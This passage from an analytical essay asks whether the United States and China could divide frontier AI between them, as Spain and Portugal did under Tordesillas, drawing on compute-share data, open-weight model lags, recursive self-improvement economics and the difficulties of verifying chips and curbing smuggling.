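How much this matters depends on the use. When a better model exists, one that keeps a hospital's records still works as well as before, but one that defends a bank's computers becomes less useful because the attacker may have the better model. Leicht made a similar distinction to Reed. If a new material takes two years to reach production, knowing about it a few months early is worth little. It would be worth much more if factories were largely automated, or if the leaders could patent every discovery first.

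A division between two empires also might not last, because whatever lets a leader pull away from France would also let it pull away from the other leader. Anthropic makes this argument about China, on the grounds that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and that the models themselves increasingly do the research. If that is right, one of the two would soon have little need of a partner, and the other would expect this.

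Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt only partly belong in this camp, although their essay calls both countries empires. According to Infobae, they compare frontier models to the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain and the oil behind American power in the twentieth century. But they argue that empires rarely fall to an outside enemy. More often, defending what they hold exhausts their money, the consent of the people they govern or the loyalty of their elites.

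One of their examples is the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which in 1906 suddenly made the rest of Britain's battle fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. A training method that needed far fewer chips could do something similar to American data centres. The three authors also think that empires, which used to take a century or more to rise and decline, now do so at machine speed. On that view, even a firm division might not last long.

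Portugal's long hold on the Cape route and Spain's on Mexico and Peru support this forecast. The Dutch are evidence against it, since they arrived a century late and still sailed the Cape route more safely than the Portuguese. The comparison with silver also supports it less than it first seems to, because much of the silver ended up with Spain's rivals. A defender of the forecast could answer that AI, unlike a carrack, may design better versions of itself. The forecast depends heavily on whether that happens.

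### The two would not agree to share

A partition needs two governments that would each settle for a part, but some influential Americans have called for outright victory. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such language back to 2017 and connects it to companies that wanted military contracts or lighter regulation.

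Anthropic's paper is more careful than Wang's advertisement. The company wants the United States and its allies to lead China by 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. It asks Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling, limit Chinese use of foreign data centres, outlaw distillation attacks and promote American AI abroad. In the scenario it hopes for, Chinese companies compete for customers only in a few autocracies, and China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the scenario it fears, Chinese laboratories are a few months behind, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. The two powers do not divide the world between them in either scenario.

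The company expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thinks would go best while the United States is far ahead. This leaves room for agreements on particular dangers, but little for a partition. A government that expects to be two years ahead has little reason to give up half the market now, and the other government would have to trust promises from a rival that was getting stronger.

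The nearest Chinese equivalent is an older and less specific plan, published in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal leaves room for another leader. Anthropic adds that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them, but Anthropic is describing a rival. McGee, in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, thinks Chinese companies are making a different bet, putting "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and logistics while American companies spend heavily in the hope of a single breakthrough.

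If McGee is right, a division might be easier than it looks. Castile and Portugal easily respected their line while one sailed west and the other east. However, Anthropic lists four fronts in the competition: the capability of the models, the use of AI at home, its sale around the world, and political stability. The two countries' companies therefore still want many of the same customers.

The hope of winning can prevent a bargain. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and competing lowers each power's expected payoff by 0.05. If Washington thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, it expects 0.65 from competing and will accept no smaller share. If Beijing puts its own chance at 0.5, it will want at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.10, so no division satisfies both. Their chances cannot add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is too optimistic, but neither can prove to the other in advance which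 one it is.

Now suppose both also see a 15 per cent chance that competition will end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that an agreement would remove this danger. Competing is then worth 0.545 to Washington and 0.375 to Beijing. These add up to 0.92, so a bargain becomes possible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rests on a shared fear of this kind and includes a full draft text. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone, themselves included, from advancing towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They would be the first members of its executive council, and each could check independently that the other was complying. The agreement would start with few parties so that it could adapt quickly, though the council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI. Outsiders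 would probably resent this less than an agreement that let only two countries build such AI, because the leaders would accept the same limits as everyone else.

In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of any such arms control agreement. He described one race between companies and another between superpowers, both barely under control. The oral understanding the presidents reached in November covers military decisions and does not limit what either country may build.

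Critics say this forecast takes a rivalry for granted and may help to produce it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's view to religious doctrine, arguing that its beliefs go unquestioned and that the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict. Transformer argues that talk of a race has made cooperation harder in both countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that people within each government still disagree about what winning would mean. This could make either side more willing to settle, but could also leave negotiators without clear instructions.

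Without a bargain, outsiders would have two suppliers competing for them, and the middle-power strategies would make more sense. But courting a leader has drawbacks. Britain has chosen to stay close to the United States, which nonetheless reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over British food safety standards. Other countries have less to offer. A columnist for El País Uruguay observed that in both of Anthropic's scenarios, others install their systems in Latin America, which has no say in the rules. If one leader did eventually win, outsiders could no longer use competition between suppliers as leverage.

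The third forecast draws on the quarrel over the Moluccas and on the land that Spain and Portugal each settled on the other's side of the line. The evidence against it is that the two crowns made a treaty only fifteen years after ending a war, and that Charles V sold his claim to the Moluccas instead of continuing to fight.

The best explanation is probably that neither crown expected the other's discoveries to threaten its survival. Cloves made a king richer, but few people thought they would let him conquer his neighbour. Anthropic expects frontier AI to alter the military balance. If governments came to see AI mainly as a source of profit, they would have less reason to refuse a share.

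## Where the forecasts disagree and what the evidence shows

The first two forecasts disagree about how quickly outsiders can follow the leaders, how much computing power they can get, and whether a lead grows by itself. Researchers have started to measure all three. There is much less evidence on whether two governments could police a partition together, or whether outsiders would get in soon enough to matter.

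### How far behind the outsiders are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many AI test results into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

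The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and most of the others are American. The four-month lag therefore mainly measures how closely one possible signatory follows the other, and it is weak evidence that outsiders could keep up.

The gap is also longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber security and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as the public tests show, so four months would be nearer eight. The private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers sometimes run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may make the models perform worse.

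To see where third countries stand, we need to compare their best models on one index at one date. These scores are from the *LLM Leaderboard*, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, at the end of October 2026.

| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model | China | 32 |
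| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates, apparently | 18 |
| Command A+ | Canada | 6 |

The best model from a third country, Mistral Large 4, is 33 points behind the best American model and 20 behind the best Chinese one. It is also expensive for its performance, at $2.06 per test task. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scores 28 for $0.15, and the Chinese open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 30 for $0.26. A hospital that needed nothing better than Mistral's model would still have a financial reason to choose an American or Chinese one.

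These scores describe a single month. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a profile of the French company, gives its Medium 3.5 model a score of 5, so Mistral has improved, although Large 4 is presumably a much bigger model. Nobody can convert the 33 points into months, because Artificial Analysis has replaced its tests, and older American models such as OpenAI's o3 have no score on the current version. Korean and Indian models, including LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and Sarvam 105B, also lack scores. The index leaves out multilingual ability, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports separately. A model that is excellent in Tamil but mediocre at programming would score badly and might still win customers in Chennai.

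Outsiders can also use Chinese open-weight models, and even Mistral's own list of eleven models includes GLM-5.2, developed by the Chinese company Z.ai. But the best Chinese model in the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is not open-weight, and it scores 14 points higher than the best Chinese open-weight model.

Running last year's American models on the current index would show how many months Mistral is behind. If the same comparison showed its next two or three models trailing by a year or less, the forecast of erosion would look much stronger. That evidence would be weaker if Mistral had trained those models on the answers of American or Chinese models, since the signatories could try to stop that.

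### Who has the computing power

About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China (including the chips it makes itself) and about 18 per cent to other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier Epoch AI count of clusters of AI chips, for May 2025, put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The two counts use different methods, so the lower figure does not mean that China's share has fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

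The figures for China are the least certain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat theirs as a lower bound because the figures cover only verified systems and China publishes little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that wanted to ration computing power would therefore have to deal with only a few owners, all of them American. But these companies rent out much of their computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so the ownership figures do not show who is using the chips.

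American companies also run many of the data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment, and 56 per cent of the investment in projects meant for AI. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 5 per cent of the investment. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11 per cent of the investment. If the American share of investment also applied to the 18 per cent of the world's computing power that is outside the two leading countries, American law would reach about four fifths of the total.

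That is only a rough guess, because 36 per cent of the money had no identifiable operator and the researchers stopped collecting data in autumn 2024, before Trump's chip deals with the Gulf states. A government can also claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. The French government can send police to a data centre near Paris, while the American government can only give orders to the company that runs it.

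American and Chinese operators seldom work in the same places. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in 8. The Chinese companies mostly worked in Africa and South Asia, and the American companies in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East.

A census by Oxford researchers, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of the regional hubs of nine big cloud companies. These hubs were in 33 countries, including only one in South America (Brazil) and one in Africa (South Africa). Only the United States, China and a few European countries had hubs run by their own companies. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it somewhat exaggerates this concentration.

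Building more data centres at home may not reduce dependence on American technology as much as governments hope. According to an index cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), countries that leave American cloud companies mostly become dependent on another layer of American technology, such as chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion, but the Saudi plan still depends on what Washington allows.

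All of this supports the forecast that nobody else could keep up. But building a good model takes much less computing power than the leaders' totals suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148 on the capabilities index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 after about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, although Epoch calls that figure speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot got nearly the same score with about a tenth of the computing power. American companies suspect Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, which may be part of the reason.

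An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent efficiency, it does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months. Over that period, Moonshot's training run would have needed fewer than 2,000 H100s, and GPT-5's about 21,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, 18 per cent of which is about three million.

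These numbers cover only the final training run. Experiments, failed attempts and serving millions of customers take far more chips. Outsiders have also used very little of their capacity for training. The writer Dror Poleg finds that almost all the computing power behind the leading models in Epoch's database went into American and Chinese ones. Most likely, the concentration of computing power keeps outsiders away from the frontier and from selling AI on a large scale, but does not stop a determined country from building a model several months or a year out of date.

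The two leaders also depend on Taiwan's factories, but Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

We would learn how much control the leaders have if Washington ordered American operators to cut off a large foreign customer. If the customer moved its work to a local data centre within a few weeks, the high American share would matter less than it seems. If its work stopped for a year, the outsiders would have little control over the three million chips counted as theirs.

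### Whether a lead compounds

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. Even if the figure is accurate, we cannot tell from it whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

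*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and co-authors, distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, as when programmers use one model to write the software that trains the next. AI and most other technologies have had such loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration, which is much rarer, requires AI systems to speed up their own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Whether fully automating AI research would cause it depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, though some writers assume that automation would be enough.

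Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research effort as the one before, and better models raise the available effort by half each time. If the last doubling took 8 months, the next will take 8 × 2 ÷ 1.5, or 10.7 months, and the one after that about 14. Progress slows even though every model helps build its successor. If better models instead multiplied the effort by 2.5 each time, the next doubling would take 6.4 months and the one after that 5.1, and progress would keep accelerating.

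At present an observer could not easily tell these cases apart, because outside inputs are growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or about 1.8 times over 8 months. If research effort rose in proportion, it would grow 2.7 times (1.5 × 1.8) in the first case, and the next doubling would take about 6 months. Progress would seem to be accelerating on its own, although most of the acceleration would come from buying chips.

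The four-month lag is also an average for January to May, when Claude led much less of Anthropic's research than it did in August. If automated research had begun to compound, the followers' lag should have grown since then. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months covers only cyber security, so it can't be compared with the earlier average.

A lead can also grow in a more ordinary way, through higher revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the American companies can buy many more chips for their next models. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to the American models than the revenue gap would suggest.

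The supply of chips may soon limit the leading AI companies. They do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch doubts that chip production could speed up enough to keep progress at its present pace. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says that chip production is already holding back data centre construction and that new factories take years to build.

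A shortage of computing power would hurt the leaders, but it would also provide the missing evidence on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. If growth in computing power fell by half and the best models kept improving just as fast, AI would have to be doing much of the work of improving them. If progress slowed too, the 26 per cent would look more like a convenience for Anthropic's researchers.

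### Whether the two governments could check and enforce

The signatories would have to know how many chips exist, where they are and what people are doing with them. Chips that no longer appear in the records would be difficult to count, even though only a few companies make them and Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the total.

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China up to the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, China's total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100 equivalents. An agreement that gave China a fixed allowance would therefore begin with a dispute over how much computing power it already had, much as the experts of 1524 could not agree on where the Moluccas were.

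The evidence for smuggling is patchy. Epoch AI relied partly on journalists who had interviewed traders, seen sales contracts and photographed restricted chips in China. Some chips may appear twice in its data, once when they left the legal market and again when someone resold them. Another source is customs records, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two governments that shared their records and both wanted to find such discrepancies could do so much faster than a research institute can.

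Big data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity. Researchers outside China estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Small data centres are easier to miss. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the 2,000 chips that could have trained Kimi K2.5 would need less than 3 megawatts. Many ordinary office and data buildings use that much. Enforcing a partition that forbade France or India to train anything above that level would require inspectors inside many buildings.

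Finding the chips does not show how they are being used, because a data centre where a company is training a new model looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. Richardson and colleagues discuss a proposal for data-centre operators to keep records, check AI companies' claims about their use of computing power, and enforce the rules. American operators could do this for perhaps half of the foreign investment in the study. But Beijing would have to trust American companies' records, and Washington would have to trust those of Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Engineers have also proposed building meters or locks into chips, but this would not affect the millions already sold. None of these methods is yet a working system that two rival governments use on each other.

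The nearest thing to a record of enforcement is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. The controls have probably made computing power scarce and expensive there without stopping the best Chinese laboratories. Some people think the controls have worked, because Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch expects that share to fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Others think the controls have failed, because Chinese companies have got enough computing power through smuggling and renting to build the best models outside the United States. We don't know how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so we can't tell how much difference the controls have made.

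Outsiders would find such controls harder to evade than China has, since none of them has a chipmaker like Huawei. CNAS argues that the scarcity of chips also gives the United States more leverage, presumably because Nvidia can find another buyer for any chip that Washington stops it from selling. Because of this scarcity, the United States hardly needs China's help to ration chips now, as Huawei makes too few to replace Nvidia in the countries that Washington might refuse.

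China could also contribute to a partition by no longer publishing its models. The three best open-weight models at the end of October, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, were all Chinese. If China withheld their successors, outsiders would lose their cheapest way of keeping up, and Washington cannot cut off that access on its own. Beijing would be giving up much of its influence in poorer countries, so it would want major concessions in return. It could police its own companies more easily than the United States could police the world's data centres, but a single leak would be enough to give outsiders a model.

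We would learn more from a small trial than from another round of estimates. Each government could declare the chips in one large data centre and let the other's inspectors count them. The inspection would be more useful if it included a training run, to test whether inspectors could measure the run without learning how the model worked. The two governments could arrange something like this through the dialogue their presidents agreed to in September, without promising to exclude anyone.

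### Whether erosion would come in time

Outsiders first intruded on the Tordesillas partition within a few years of the treaty. This is a more relevant comparison for AI than the 154 years Spain took to recognise an outsider's rights in the Indies by public treaty, since few people on either side of the argument about AI expect the question to stay open that long. Equivalent intrusions have already happened in AI. People outside the United States and China have weaker models of their own and have downloaded Chinese ones, so they would already have AI models if the two countries signed a partition in 2027.

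The signatories would then be trying to stay ahead, and the faster the total grows, the harder it would be for outsiders to catch up. Suppose a group of countries planned to buy a tenth of the AI computing power now sold in a year, and took four years to raise the money and build the data centres. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, they would be 39 times larger by then, and the group would have about a four-hundredth of that year's sales. It would have to increase its budget every year to keep its share. Growth will probably slow before then, for the reasons Epoch gives, which would help the outsiders.

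The same growth also gives outsiders more computing power than the leaders have today. If the world's total only doubled every year until 2031, it would be 32 times its present size. The 16 per cent that Europe 2031 forecasts will be outside the United States and China would be about five times the whole world's present total. Outsiders could then probably train better models than any that exist now, even if the leaders had moved further ahead.

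The answer therefore depends on whether AI matters most in uses where a fixed level of capability is enough or in uses, such as cyber defence, where only the gap between rivals counts. In the first kind of use, if an outsider reaches that level five years late, the partition has only delayed it.

Early control might become permanent if the leaders could use a temporary lead to stop others from catching up. This could happen if AI progress began to accelerate on its own, because the gap would then keep growing. A government with much better AI might also find every smuggled chip, or build its own version of the Dutch chipmaking machines that everyone now depends on. Nobody has shown that either route is likely, but outsiders could not rely on having as much time as the Dutch had against Spain and Portugal.

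A less dramatic kind of permanence is already visible in data centres, where the only identified operators in 26 countries are American. A hospital or tax office that has run its work through the same foreign company for ten years will find it costly to leave, whatever other models become available. Spain kept Mexico in much the same way, long after its rivals had better ships. American companies can gain this position without an agreement with China, and a later agreement might only confirm it.

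The most useful figure to watch is the outsiders' lag measured in doublings of the leaders' capability instead of months. If the lag of Mistral's successors fell from 12 months to 9 while the doubling time fell from 8 months to 3, they would go from one and a half doublings behind to three. Reports that the outsiders were catching up would be misleading, because they would be further behind in capability despite the shorter lag in months.
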